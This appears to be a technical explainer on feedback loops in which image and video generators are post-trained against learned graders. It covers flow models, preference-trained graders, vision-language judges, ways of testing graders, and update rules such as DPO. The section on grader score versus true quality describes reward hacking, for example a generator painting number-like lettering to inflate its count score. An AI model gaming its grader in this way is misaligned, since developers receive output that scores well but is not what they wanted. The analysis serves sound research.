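# Feedback Loops Between Image and Video Generators and the Learned Models That Grade Them

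## How one round of generating, grading and updating works

An image or video generator is a model that produces pictures or clips, usually from a written prompt. Developers first train it on a very large, loosely curated collection of material, then put it through a shorter second stage, post-training, which narrows its output towards what people want. Post-training can use a feedback loop. In each round of the loop, the generator produces several samples for a prompt, a second learned model called the grader scores them, and a training algorithm changes the generator to make samples like the high-scoring ones more likely. Papers also call the grader a reward model, verifier, judge or critic.

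*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the generator drew three monkeys for the prompt "four brown monkeys". The critic, a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text together and answers in text), detected the wrong count, and the system passed that diagnosis back to the generator in words. Most loops pass back only a number, which is much simpler to train on but loses the information about which requirement failed.

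### From noise to a picture

Most image generators today are diffusion or flow models. Both start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture is left. For a flow model, training begins with a clean image $x_0$ and a sample of pure noise $\epsilon$, and mixes them:

$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

At $\sigma = 0$ the mixture is the clean image, and at $\sigma = 1$ it is all noise. The network receives the mixture, the noise level $\sigma$ and the prompt, and learns to predict $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the clean image to the noise. Generation starts at $\sigma = 1$ and repeatedly takes a short step against the predicted direction. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 steps.

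A very noisy image is compatible with many clean ones, so the early predictions are rough averages. Layout settles before detail, so the early steps largely determine how many monkeys appear, and the late steps determine the texture of their fur. A plain flow model is deterministic, so the same starting noise and prompt give the same picture. Many diffusion samplers add a little fresh noise at every step, so one starting point can lead to different pictures. The whole process usually runs on a compressed code for the image, called a latent, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end, as *Steering Fields* (2026) describes.

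Video generators of this type apply the same procedure to a block of frames at once, so that the frames fit together. A video takes more computation to generate than an image, and there is more to grade. For example, one of four monkeys in a clip may pass behind a branch and never reappear, or all four may remain but slide along without moving their legs.

### Scoring the samples and changing the generator

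Suppose the generator draws four pictures for the prompt, each from different noise. Three of them show three monkeys and one shows four. The grader scores them 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8 (invented numbers). Many current loops convert each score into a group-relative advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.23, so the advantages are roughly −0.85, −0.43, −0.43 and +1.71. The update makes the denoising steps behind the fourth picture more likely and those behind the other three less likely. The next round draws new samples from the changed generator. Groups are larger in practice. For example, *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 samples per prompt.

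If the generator never draws four monkeys, no sample earns a high score and the loop has nothing to reinforce. Such a prompt can still improve because all prompts share one set of weights. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on prompts about animals doing human things, including "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model never got right. They judged that this prompt would probably never have improved if the model had trained on it alone, but it did improve because training on easier prompts carried over.

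Some loops use comparisons instead of numerical scores. A preference pair is two samples for the same prompt with a label marking which is better, such as the picture with four monkeys over one with three. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes two uses for these pairs. Developers can train a grader to give the preferred sample a higher score, or they can skip the grader and train the generator directly on the pairs.

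A loop also needs some way of telling how far the generator has moved from where it started. The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares the probabilities $p$ of the current generator's outputs with the probabilities $q$ that a reference model, often the generator before the loop began, assigns to the same outputs:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

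The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. For example, considering only the number of monkeys in each picture, if the original generator draws four monkeys 20% of the time and three otherwise, and training raises the 20% to 60%, the divergence is $0.6\ln 3 + 0.4\ln 0.5$, or about 0.38. At 99% it is about 1.54. Many loops subtract a multiple of the divergence from the score, so that the generator stays near the reference unless the gain in score outweighs the penalty. The penalty depends on the size of the change, not on whether the change is desirable. The rise from 20% to 60% correct, which the developer wanted, is penalised as much as a shift of equal size towards garish colours.

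### Why a model does the grading

People should do the grading when there are only a few hundred images, but a training run can produce hundreds of thousands. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) describes a run with 32 prompts per step, 16 images per prompt and 600 steps, which comes to 307,200 images. At ten seconds an image, one person would need about 850 hours to grade them. McAllister and colleagues train for up to 1,000 epochs with 432 pairs of images in each, or up to 864,000 images. People also can't label these images in advance, because each batch comes from a generator that the previous batch has just changed, so training would have to wait for the annotators at every step.

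A learned grader lets developers collect human judgements once and reuse them. The LAION aesthetics predictor, which Black and colleagues used as one of their graders, was trained on 176,000 human ratings and can score any number of new images. The grader in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) handles both images and videos. It takes about one second to give only a verdict, or three seconds to include a short rationale.

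An exact test can replace a learned grader for a few visual properties, as it can for arithmetic or computer code. Black and colleagues, for example, trained generators to produce images that compress into small files, and file size can be measured directly. But no formula exists for good composition or expressive lighting. McAllister and colleagues call what developers actually want the "true reward", and point out that everything a loop can optimize is a proxy for it.

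Counting the monkeys in an image usually isn't an exact check, because something has to find the monkeys first. *GenEval* (2023), a widely used benchmark, uses an object detector for this, which is itself a learned model. *EPIC* (2026) audited images that GenEval had marked as failures and found disagreements with the detector in every category, including counting. One of the failed images was a response to the prompt "a photo of three apples", in which the detector had counted two.

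Imperfect graders can still be very useful. In *DRM* (2026), a grader trained only on human preferences, not specifically on counting, raised a generator's counting accuracy on GenEval from 0.50 to 0.80. For example, the generator failed a prompt for four knives before the training but drew four afterwards. GenEval was not used in the training, so this is decent evidence that the images themselves improved.

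### Grader score and true quality

The grader score is the number the grader gives a sample, and true quality is the rating careful human judges would give it. The loop optimizes the grader score in order to improve true quality, but the two can diverge in several ways.

Exploitation, which most papers call reward hacking, means that the generator raises the grader score while true quality stays flat or falls. Black and colleagues observed a clear case with prompts that asked for a given number of animals. Their grader relied on a vision-language model to describe each picture, and that model tends to treat text in an image as an accurate description of it. The generator began producing lettering that resembled the requested number. One picture showed eight turtles under the text "sixx ttutttas". Some samples happened to contain number-like marks, those samples scored higher, and the updates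 made such marks more common.

Exploitation can also be less obvious. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, found attractive, coherent images that had drifted from their prompts, such as a white truck that had become a van.

Saturation means that the grader gives nearly the same score to all current samples, so it no longer ranks them usefully. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a small scale. The study paired clean images with malformed ones for the same prompt and ran several graders on both. For "a wooden table and a fabric hat", an object detector gave both images 1.0 because both contained a table and a hat, which is all it measures. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. Once a generator reliably places every object, whole groups of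 samples get the same score, and the update has no score differences to work from.

Staleness is a fixed grader's loss of accuracy as the generator starts to produce samples unlike those the grader was trained on. For example, a grader trained to count monkeys in photographs may miscount them in flat cartoons, where overlapping bodies merge into one outline. Black and colleagues saw this kind of drift in their alignment runs, where nearly all the samples became more cartoon-like, although the objective did not specify that style. Chen and Pan measured the loss of accuracy by holding a grader fixed while the generator trained and comparing the grader's rankings with those of three outside graders. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point.

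Staleness and exploitation are easy to confuse because they often occur together. A stale grader makes errors on unfamiliar images, whether or not the generator's updates exploit those errors. Exploitation begins when the updates favour samples that the grader scores too high, which can also happen with familiar images.

### Where the idea comes from

Learned graders are older than diffusion models. In 2014 Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator $G$ against a second network, the discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than from $G$. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side improving in response to the other. The two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

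$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real images a high probability of being real. The second is high when $D$ gives a low probability to $G(z)$, the image that the generator makes from random noise $z$. Training updates $D$ to raise the total, then $G$ to lower it, and repeats. For any fixed generator the best possible discriminator is

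$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated images. If the generator matches the data perfectly, this equals one half everywhere. So the score of a perfect image in this game is 0.5, and a better discriminator can push an unchanged generator's score down. A score from a grader that is itself in training says little unless one also knows which version of the grader gave it.

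Goodfellow and colleagues also had trouble balancing the training of the two models. Early in training, the generator's images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them all with confidence, and the generator gets almost no signal about how to improve. They changed the generator's objective to avoid this. If the generator trains too long without enough updates to the discriminator, it may turn many different noise inputs into the same image.

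Training a discriminator requires no human opinions, only labels showing which images are real. This limits its usefulness, because a realistic photograph is not necessarily a good one. From about 2023, researchers turned to graders trained on human preferences, including ImageReward, HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore, all from that year. Black and colleagues also showed in 2023 that reinforcement learning could train a diffusion model against almost any score. Researchers have since returned to discriminators, combining them with preference graders. Mao and colleagues start with a preference grader and retrain it during the run to distinguish reference images from generated ones.

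### How loops differ

The loops in the literature differ mainly in which models they update. Some leave the weights of both models unchanged and use the grader only to pick the best of several samples from the generator. Most update only the generator. Others also refresh the grader, meaning they retrain it on samples from the current generator, either in alternation with the generator or at longer intervals.

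The verdicts can come from people, another model or the grader itself. People can judge outputs live, or a grader can learn from their past choices. McAllister and colleagues report that their method needs little enough data to train on live human preferences. The vision-language critic that detected the missing monkey is an example of another model supplying the verdicts. If the grader supplies its own labels, refreshing it adds no outside information about what is good.

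Finally, the generator and the grader may be parts of one network, called a unified model, in which one branch produces images and another interprets them. In *Read It Back* (2026), the interpreting branch scores an image by how probable the original prompt is given that image, so an image from which "four brown monkeys" is easy to recover scores well. *SRUM* (2025) has a model grade its own saved images and then trains it on them, weighted by the grades. *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) trains the two branches against each other. The generating branch proposes four images for a description, a check removes the ones that do not match, and the interpreting branch writes eight descriptions of each remaining image. The interpreting branch then trains on the image it described worst.

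| What changes | Source of the verdicts | Shared weights? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | A fixed grader | Usually not | Picking the best of several samples |
| Generator | A fixed grader trained on human ratings, or a general vision-language model | No | Black and colleagues |
| Generator and grader in turn | Real or reference images count as good, generated ones as bad | No | Goodfellow and colleagues; Mao and colleagues |
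| Generator | The model's own interpreting branch | Depends on the design | *Read It Back*; *SRUM* |

When the generator and grader share trainable weights, an update meant only for the generator can also change the grader. Chen and Pan found that this happens. If the grader is a separate model, a developer can freeze it, so a score of 0.8 in round ten comes from the same function as a score of 0.8 in round one.

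## Choosing a grader and testing it before training starts

Freezing a grader helps only if its scores agree with people's judgments of the generator's output. That agreement depends on how the grader computes its score and on which images or videos it learned from. Before training starts, developers can measure the agreement on a few hundred labelled samples. Published graders often do worse on such a test than on the benchmarks their makers report.

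### Scores learned from preferences

HPS, PickScore and ImageReward build on image-text encoders, which are networks already trained to match pictures with captions. HPS and PickScore use CLIP, which turns the picture into one list of numbers and the prompt into another. The score is higher when the two lists point in more similar directions. ImageReward feeds the picture and prompt into a joint encoder, and a small extra network turns the result into a score. Without further training, these encoders measure only how well a caption fits a picture. Training on human choices makes the score also depend on which picture people prefer when both fit the prompt.

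The usual objective for this training is the Bradley-Terry loss or a close variant. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, used it as the starting point for VideoReward, a video grader that many later papers call VideoAlign. For a prompt $y$, a preferred sample $x^w$, a rejected sample $x^l$ and a grader score $r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x^w,y) - r(x^l,y)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

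The value of $\sigma$ is the grader's predicted probability that people choose $x^w$. If the picture of four monkeys scores one point above the picture of three, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point below, the loss is 1.31.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't set a zero point or make scores comparable across prompts. A picture of a castle that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a picture of a monkey that scores 2. This isn't a problem for group-relative advantages, which compare samples for the same prompt, but it is for a loop that picks the best samples across many prompts.

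Developers could instead ask people for ratings and train the grader to predict them. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators rate each video from 1 to 5 and choose between pairs, and then trained graders on growing subsets of the data. The graders trained on pairs were more accurate at every subset size. Liu and colleagues explain that annotators can often choose between two videos they rated the same.

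Sometimes people see no difference at all. The plain Bradley-Terry grader gave many of these tied pairs clearly different scores, which is a problem in a loop because group-relative advantages divide by the group's standard deviation. If a meaningless gap of 0.01 is the only difference in a group, the division makes it as influential as a real gap of 1. VideoReward therefore uses a version of the loss with a third outcome, in which the probability that people prefer A is

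$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta\, e^{r_B}}$$

VideoReward sets $\theta = 5$, which gives two videos with equal scores a two-in-three chance of a tie. After this training, the score differences for tied pairs clustered near zero.

Encoder-based scorers need little compute, since they produce a score in one pass through a fairly small network. The score is continuous, so samples in a group rarely tie. But these scorers don't explain the score, and an encoder that compresses a whole picture into one list of numbers tends to preserve the general impression better than the exact number of objects.

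### Vision-language models

A developer can ask a vision-language model to score a picture without training it further, but the scores are often too uniform to be useful. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to rate 240 videos from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged 4.75 with a standard deviation of 0.20, while human ratings averaged about 3.65. On 240 pairs with a known human preference, it gave the two videos different scores 58 times. It matched the human preference in 54 of those pairs, but the 182 tied pairs would have contributed nothing to a preference-based update.

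Reading the model's probabilities instead of its written answer recovers much of the lost signal. Before a language model writes a digit, it assigns a probability $P(v)$ to each possible digit $v$, and the grader can take the average:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{v=1}^{5} v \cdot P(v)$$

A video with a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4 scores 4.6, and one with the percentages reversed scores 4.4. A written answer would hide how close each was. With this weighted average, the same untrained model separated 239 of the 240 pairs and agreed with people on about 190 of them. The method needs access to the probabilities, which Tang and colleagues could not get for the closed model Gemini-3.1-Pro.

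For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture shows four brown monkeys, the equivalent score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that RewardDance, a grader that uses token probabilities, relies on reference samples or pairwise comparisons.

*VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the most likely rating by its probability. A 4 with 60% probability becomes 2.4, while a 3 with 95% becomes 2.85, so the grader can rank the worse video higher because it gives that video's rating a higher probability. The average in the formula above avoids this.

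Another option is to have the model write out its reasoning before it scores. Wang and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model, using the text-alignment pairs in Liu and colleagues' VideoGen-RewardBench benchmark. The model agreed with people on 58.9% of pairs when it scored directly and 71.2% when it wrote out its reasoning and then its score. Their own design, DeScore, reached 76.8%. It also reasons first, but a separate layer then computes the score from the video and the reasoning. This layer is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which gave steadier progress than training the whole written answer by reinforcement learning.

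Reasoning appears to reduce the number of labels a grader needs. VideoReward, which scores directly, reached 72.2% on the same pairs with only 2 billion parameters, but it was trained on 182,000 labelled comparisons, compared with 22,000 for DeScore. Wang and colleagues also randomly removed the reasoning from some of DeScore's training examples so that the scoring layer could not rely on the text alone. This raised accuracy after the first training stage from 65.4% to 67.2%.

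Writing a short rationale for every sample slows grading. Grading 307,200 images takes about 85 machine-hours at one second per verdict, and about 256 at three seconds per verdict with a rationale. Developers can divide the work among many machines, but they still pay for the same total machine-hours.

A written rationale makes a grader's wrong score easier to spot, but it may not show how the grader reached that score. For VideoScore2, human annotators gave each video three ratings and short comments, and a language model expanded the comments into the long rationales that the grader learned to imitate. The language model also proposed its own ratings, which matched the human ones exactly only 32% of the time in a check of 14,853 ratings. Another model then edited rationales that did not fit the final rating, for example by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur". A grader trained on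 such text may well learn to justify a score that it reached in another way.

### Checklists, detectors and text readers

Many prompts contain several requirements, and a grader can check them one at a time. For "four brown monkeys on a branch", it might check whether there are monkeys, whether there are exactly four, whether they are brown, and whether they are on a branch. A picture of three brown monkeys on a branch passes three of the four checks and scores 0.75. A grader that only checks whether the picture satisfies the whole prompt gives it 0, the same score as a picture of an empty forest.

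Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-C1*, calculate how much ranking information the all-or-nothing verdict loses. Let $q_k$ be the probability that a sample satisfies exactly $k$ of $K$ requirements. For two samples that satisfy different numbers of requirements, the probability that the verdict puts them in the right order is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{2\,q_K(1-q_K)}{1-\sum_{k=0}^{K} q_k^2}$$

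Suppose that 10% of the pictures satisfy one requirement, 30% two, 40% three and 20% all four. The formula gives $0.32/0.70$, or about 46%. In the other 54% of cases, both pictures miss at least one requirement and tie at zero, even though one satisfies more than the other. The share of satisfied questions orders all these pairs correctly, provided that the questions cover the whole prompt and the grader answers them all correctly.

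Real graders make mistakes, so the practical gain is smaller than the formula suggests. On ViVerBench, a test of visual checking, a model trained to give graded scores reached 68.4%, compared with 67.2% for the same base model trained on yes-or-no verdicts. The stronger argument for checklists is that they distinguish between imperfect samples, which make up most of a generator's output on a hard prompt.

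Four questions still allow only five different scores, and the grader can't distinguish between samples that satisfy all of them. Equal weights can also be misleading, because showing any monkeys at all counts as much as showing exactly four. VisionReward, a grader for images and videos, uses a fixed set of questions with weights learned from human preferences. RewardVerse has a model write the criteria and weights for each prompt before it receives the video, so that it can't adjust its standards to the sample. RewardVerse then computes the score for each criterion from token probabilities.

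In the untrained Qwen model, adding written criteria to the probability method raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.26 to 0.47, closer to the spread of human ratings, but agreement with people fell from 79.5% to 75.4% of pairs. More varied scores are useful only if the variation follows quality. Training made up for the lost agreement. With the same 480 labelled pairs, the full RewardVerse method reached a correlation of 0.53 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for a model trained to score directly.

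Object detectors and text readers check narrower properties. A detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture, and a short program compares the objects' number, colour and position with the prompt. A text reader transcribes the lettering in the picture. A common score is one minus the ratio of single-character corrections needed to the length of the requested text. If the requested text is "FOUR MONKEYS" and the picture shows "FOUR MONKYS", one correction in twelve characters gives a score of 0.92.

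These tools need little compute, and a developer can inspect the boxes or the transcription behind any score. But a detector still counts a badly drawn monkey as a monkey, so a loop that uses one also needs a grader for overall quality.

### What changes with video

Most video graders adapt vision-language models, which receive only some of a clip's frames. VideoReward and DeScore both use two frames per second. At that rate, the grader receives ten of the 80 frames in a five-second clip that runs at 16 frames per second. If a monkey disappears for a quarter of a second between two of those ten frames, its absence can't affect the score. Jerky motion is also hard to detect from stills half a second apart.

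Frame spacing matters as well as the number of frames. Liu and colleagues found that sampling frames at a constant interval gave much better judgements of motion than sampling a constant number per clip, especially when clips differed in length. With a constant number, the gaps between frames grow with clip length, so the same walk seems faster in a longer video.

VideoReward scores visual quality, motion quality and text alignment separately. Its input is the video followed by the prompt, with a marker for each score. The visual and motion quality markers sit between the video and the prompt, so those scores can depend only on the video, while the text alignment marker comes after the prompt. Earlier designs produced all the scores from one marker at the end, so the same video could get different visual scores with different prompts.

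Separate scores also show weaknesses that are not visible in an overall figure. On VideoGen-RewardBench, VisionReward matched people's overall preference on 67.6% of pairs, but matched their preference for visual quality on only 59.0% and for motion on only 61.0%. The motion figure is the most relevant one for a developer who mainly wants steadier motion.

Some researchers have turned video generators into graders, because a generator has already learned how frames follow one another. In *GT-SVJ*, Shekhar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) adapted the generator CogVideoX in this way. They first trained it to separate real videos from generated ones and from damaged copies of real ones. They made the damaged copies by shuffling or repeating frames, adding noise to a segment, exchanging patches between moments, or swapping two segments. Most individual frames in a shuffled copy still look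 fine, so the model has to use their order. It then learned human preferences from 30,400 labels.

The resulting grader agreed with people on 75.2% of pairs in GenAI-Bench, which contains two-second clips from early generators. Without the training on damaged videos, agreement was 59.1%. On VideoGen-RewardBench, which has newer and longer clips, the grader reached 68.6%, compared with 73.6% for VideoReward, which had about six times as many labels. So a generator can be a good starting point for a grader, but the grader still needs preference data.

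### Grading before the picture is finished

A grader that reads the generator's latents can score a video without decoding it. Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, built one from the first eight layers of the video generator Wan2.1. A small network combines the features of all frames into a single score for motion quality. They trained the grader on latents with random amounts of added noise, so it can score a video at any stage of denoising. PRFL, the method built around this grader, can therefore correct motion early, while the generator is still determining it.

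Skipping the decoder matters most when training backpropagates the grader's score through every computation that produced it. With an ordinary grader of finished frames, this ran out of memory on a full 81-frame video. The fallback was to decode only the first frame, which contains no motion, and each training step took 72 seconds. With the latent grader, all 81 frames fitted into 67 GB and a step took 51 seconds. On 400 labelled videos from Wan2.1, Mi and colleagues measured 84.2% accuracy for their grader and 78.8% for VideoAlign.

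This test was easier than the grader's real task in two ways. Annotators had sorted the videos into good, partly good and bad, and the researchers dropped the middle group. They also measured accuracy on single videos made from different prompts and starting images, rather than on several samples for the same prompt. A grader could do well on such a test partly by recognising which scenes, such as dances, tend to come out badly, but that wouldn't help it choose among 16 versions of the same dance. The grader's accuracy hardly changed with the noise level and was still 83.4% on the noisiest latents. This fits the idea that it was partly recognising difficult scenes, although even the noisiest latents keep some trace of the motion.

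A latent grader also works with only one compressed representation, so samples from another generator usually need decoding and re-encoding before it can score them. People can't check whether a half-denoised latent's score makes sense by looking at the latent.

### Testing on samples from the generator

A grader's results on public benchmarks are a poor guide to how well it will do with a particular generator. In *Dual-IPO*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,000 videos from the generators CogVideoX-2B and WanX-1.3B. They compared three existing graders with one of their own, trained on 6,000 labelled pairs. The table shows the percentage of the time the graders agreed with human preferences on these videos and on the two public benchmarks. The benchmark figures exclude ties.

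| Grader | GenAI-Bench (early generators) | VideoGen-RewardBench (newer generators) | Samples of Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7 | 50.2 | 63.6 |
| VideoReward / VideoAlign | 72.9 | 73.6 | 65.2 |
| VisionReward | 72.4 | 67.6 | 68.4 |
| Tailored grader | – | – | 81.3 |

Their paper labels the 68.4% result "VideoReward" in the table and "VisionReward" in the text. VideoReward is another name for VideoAlign, which already has its own row, so the result is probably VisionReward's.

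The first three graders score almost the same on GenAI-Bench. On clips from newer generators, VideoScore does no better than chance. VideoReward scores highest on those clips, which are from a benchmark built by its own developers, but it falls behind VisionReward on Yang and colleagues' samples. Other graders also compare better with their rivals on their own developers' data. DeScore beat VideoAlign by 73.4% to 64.2% on pairs from its own dataset, but only by 76.8% to 72.2% on VideoGen-RewardBench.

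The tailored grader's 13-point lead probably has several causes. It was trained on videos from CogVideoX-2B, one of the two generators in the test, and on labels made under its developers' own guidelines. Yang and colleagues attribute the other graders' weaker results to different data and annotation schemes. Their grader is also much larger, with at least 13 billion parameters against VideoReward's 2 billion. The experiment can't separate these effects. Even so, a developer choosing a grader benefits from one that matches the project's own guidelines.

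Higher accuracy had only a modest effect on the generator. Yang and colleagues used each grader to choose preference pairs and trained CogVideoX-2B on them. The generator's score on VBench, an automatic benchmark for video generators, went from 80.91 to 80.87 with VideoScore, 81.27 with VideoAlign, 81.31 with the third grader and 81.54 with the tailored one. More accurate graders produced higher scores, but the tailored grader's 13-point lead in accuracy over the third grader came with a VBench gain of only 0.23 points. One likely reason is that random errors partly cancel over many thousands of pairs. Systematic errors, such as a preference for strong colours, add up, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish the two.

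A developer can run this kind of test in a few days. The samples should come from the generator with the settings planned for training, which may differ from those of the finished product. For example, in *Growing with the Generator*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained generators on videos made in 16 denoising steps and evaluated them on videos made in 50. A grader that works well on the 50-step videos could still misjudge the rougher 16-step videos it scores during training.

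Annotators should compare samples for the same prompt in random order, judge each property that matters separately, and be allowed to answer "no difference". Some pairs should be close in quality. A grader tested only on the best and worst of eight samples will have high accuracy because those comparisons are easy, but a group-relative update also depends on how it ranks the other six. A second annotator should label part of the set to show how often people agree, which is a sensible standard for judging the grader's accuracy.

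A test with more pairs can detect smaller differences between graders. If a grader's true accuracy is 65%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 200 independent pairs and about 3 with 1,000. Chance could therefore explain the 1.6-point gap between VideoScore and VideoAlign in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, but not the tailored grader's lead. The developer should also record how often the grader gives both samples the same score. Qwen was correct on 54 of the 58 pairs it scored differently, but it tied on another 182.

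### Looking for bias by content

A grader can be accurate on average and still favour certain subjects. Li and colleagues tested for this before using Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger relative of the 7-billion-parameter model, as the grader in their training method, Self-Paced GRPO. They sorted 2,000 real stock videos into 20 groups by the meaning of their captions and scored them with both VideoAlign and Qwen. Because the videos were real, the researchers expected visual quality to be roughly equal across the groups.

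Li and colleagues measured variation with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They report that category means varied by 55.84% under VideoAlign and by 3.4% under Qwen. When they used other numbers of categories, from 10 to 20, the figures ranged from 51% to 68% for VideoAlign and from 2.6% to 4.0% for Qwen. They conclude that VideoAlign is biased towards certain content and that Qwen is not. However, their description of the measure is inconsistent, because a figure caption refers to the spread of the category means but the formula computes the spread of scores within each category.

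The two percentages aren't comparable because VideoAlign's scores have no natural zero. If the category means average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the coefficient of variation is 50%. Adding 9 to every score reduces it to 5% without changing any rankings. In the tests by Li and colleagues, VideoAlign's average scores ranged from about −1.9 for text alignment to 3.5 for visual quality. They prompted Qwen for a number from 1 to 10, which keeps the mean well above zero. Some of the difference between 55.84% and 3.4% therefore comes from the scales.

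Qwen's low figure could also mean that it barely distinguishes between videos. In the test by Tang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores had a mean of 4.75 and a standard deviation of 0.20, a coefficient of variation of about 4.3%. By that measure it would look almost as fair as the larger model, yet it failed to separate three quarters of the pairs. The larger model can't be entirely insensitive, since training with it as the grader raised a generator's VBench score from 79.58 to 80.22, but that result doesn't show how much of its low variation is due to fairness.

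To separate the two explanations, the developer can damage the same real videos, for instance by blurring them or shuffling their frames as Shekhar and colleagues did, and score them again. A fair and sensitive grader's scores differ little between categories but drop clearly after the damage, while an insensitive grader's scores hardly change in either case. Comparing the drop with the gap between categories also removes the problem of the missing zero, because both are differences on the same scale. The developer can also check pairwise accuracy within each category, using labels they already have.

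Whether a content bias does harm depends on how the loop uses the scores. If a grader gives every beach video two extra points, the group-relative advantages for a beach prompt don't change, because the group's mean rises by the same two points. The bias matters when samples for one prompt differ in content. For "a family on holiday", some samples may show a beach and others a city, and the update would then favour beaches whether or not those videos were better. A useful last check is to take broad prompts from the planned training set, sort each prompt's samples by what they show, and compare the grader's preferences with the annotators'.

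## Turning scores into changes in the generator

Once a grader has passed these tests, the developer needs an update rule, a procedure for turning scores into new weights for the generator. Some rules only require the grader to pick the best sample in each group, while others require calculating how its score would change if any single pixel changed.

Most rules reuse the loss from the generator's ordinary training. Let $t$ be the noise level (the $\sigma$ of the earlier flow formula, renamed because $\sigma$ also stands for the logistic function), $y$ the prompt, and $v_\theta$ the direction that a generator with weights $\theta$ predicts. For a clean image $x_0$ mixed with noise $\epsilon$, the denoising error is

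$$\ell_\theta(x_0) = \big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,y) - (\epsilon - x_0)\big\|^2$$

Lowering this error over many noise samples and noise levels makes the generator more likely to produce images like $x_0$.

### Training on the best samples

The simplest rule keeps the highest-scoring sample in each group and lowers $\ell_\theta$ on it, as if it were a new training image. (A developer can also skip the training and give the user the best sample.) The grader only has to pick a good sample, so the scale of its scores doesn't matter. If it can't tell the samples apart, the choice is arbitrary and the generator trains on its own typical output. The rule also makes no use of the other samples in the group.

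Reward-weighted regression trains on every sample but gives the higher-scoring ones more weight, usually through a softmax:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose four pictures score 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. With $\tau = 1$ the weights are about 0.23, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.28, so the best picture counts only slightly more than the worst. With $\tau = 0.05$ the best picture gets 78% of the weight.

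*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compared these rules on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open generator with 2.5 billion parameters. With groups of 24 samples, training on the best sample in each group raised the scores over time, but softmax weighting did not. One reason could be that the softmax gave the samples nearly equal weights.

In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had much worse results when they trained only on positive examples, and scores collapsed almost immediately. Their rule gave every sample a positive weight between 0 and 1, so a mediocre picture still had a weight of about 0.5, whereas Liu and colleagues used only the best of 24. Liu and colleagues also kept the same generator supplying samples for 40 steps before replacing it. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

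### Learning from preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) began as a method for language models, and Diffusion-DPO adapts it to image generators. It starts from the goal of earning a high score while staying near a reference model. If $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, the ideal generator for that goal is

$$p^*(x|y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x|y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the score gives $r = \beta \ln(p^*/p_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. A developer can therefore replace the grader's scores in that loss with the generator's own probabilities.

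Diffusion models can't easily compute the probability of a finished image, so Diffusion-DPO substitutes the denoising error, which is lower for images that the model finds more likely. For a preferred image $x^w$ and a rejected image $x^l$, and with constant factors absorbed into $\beta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^w)-\ell_\theta(x^w)) - (\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^l)-\ell_\theta(x^l))\big]\Big)\Big]$$

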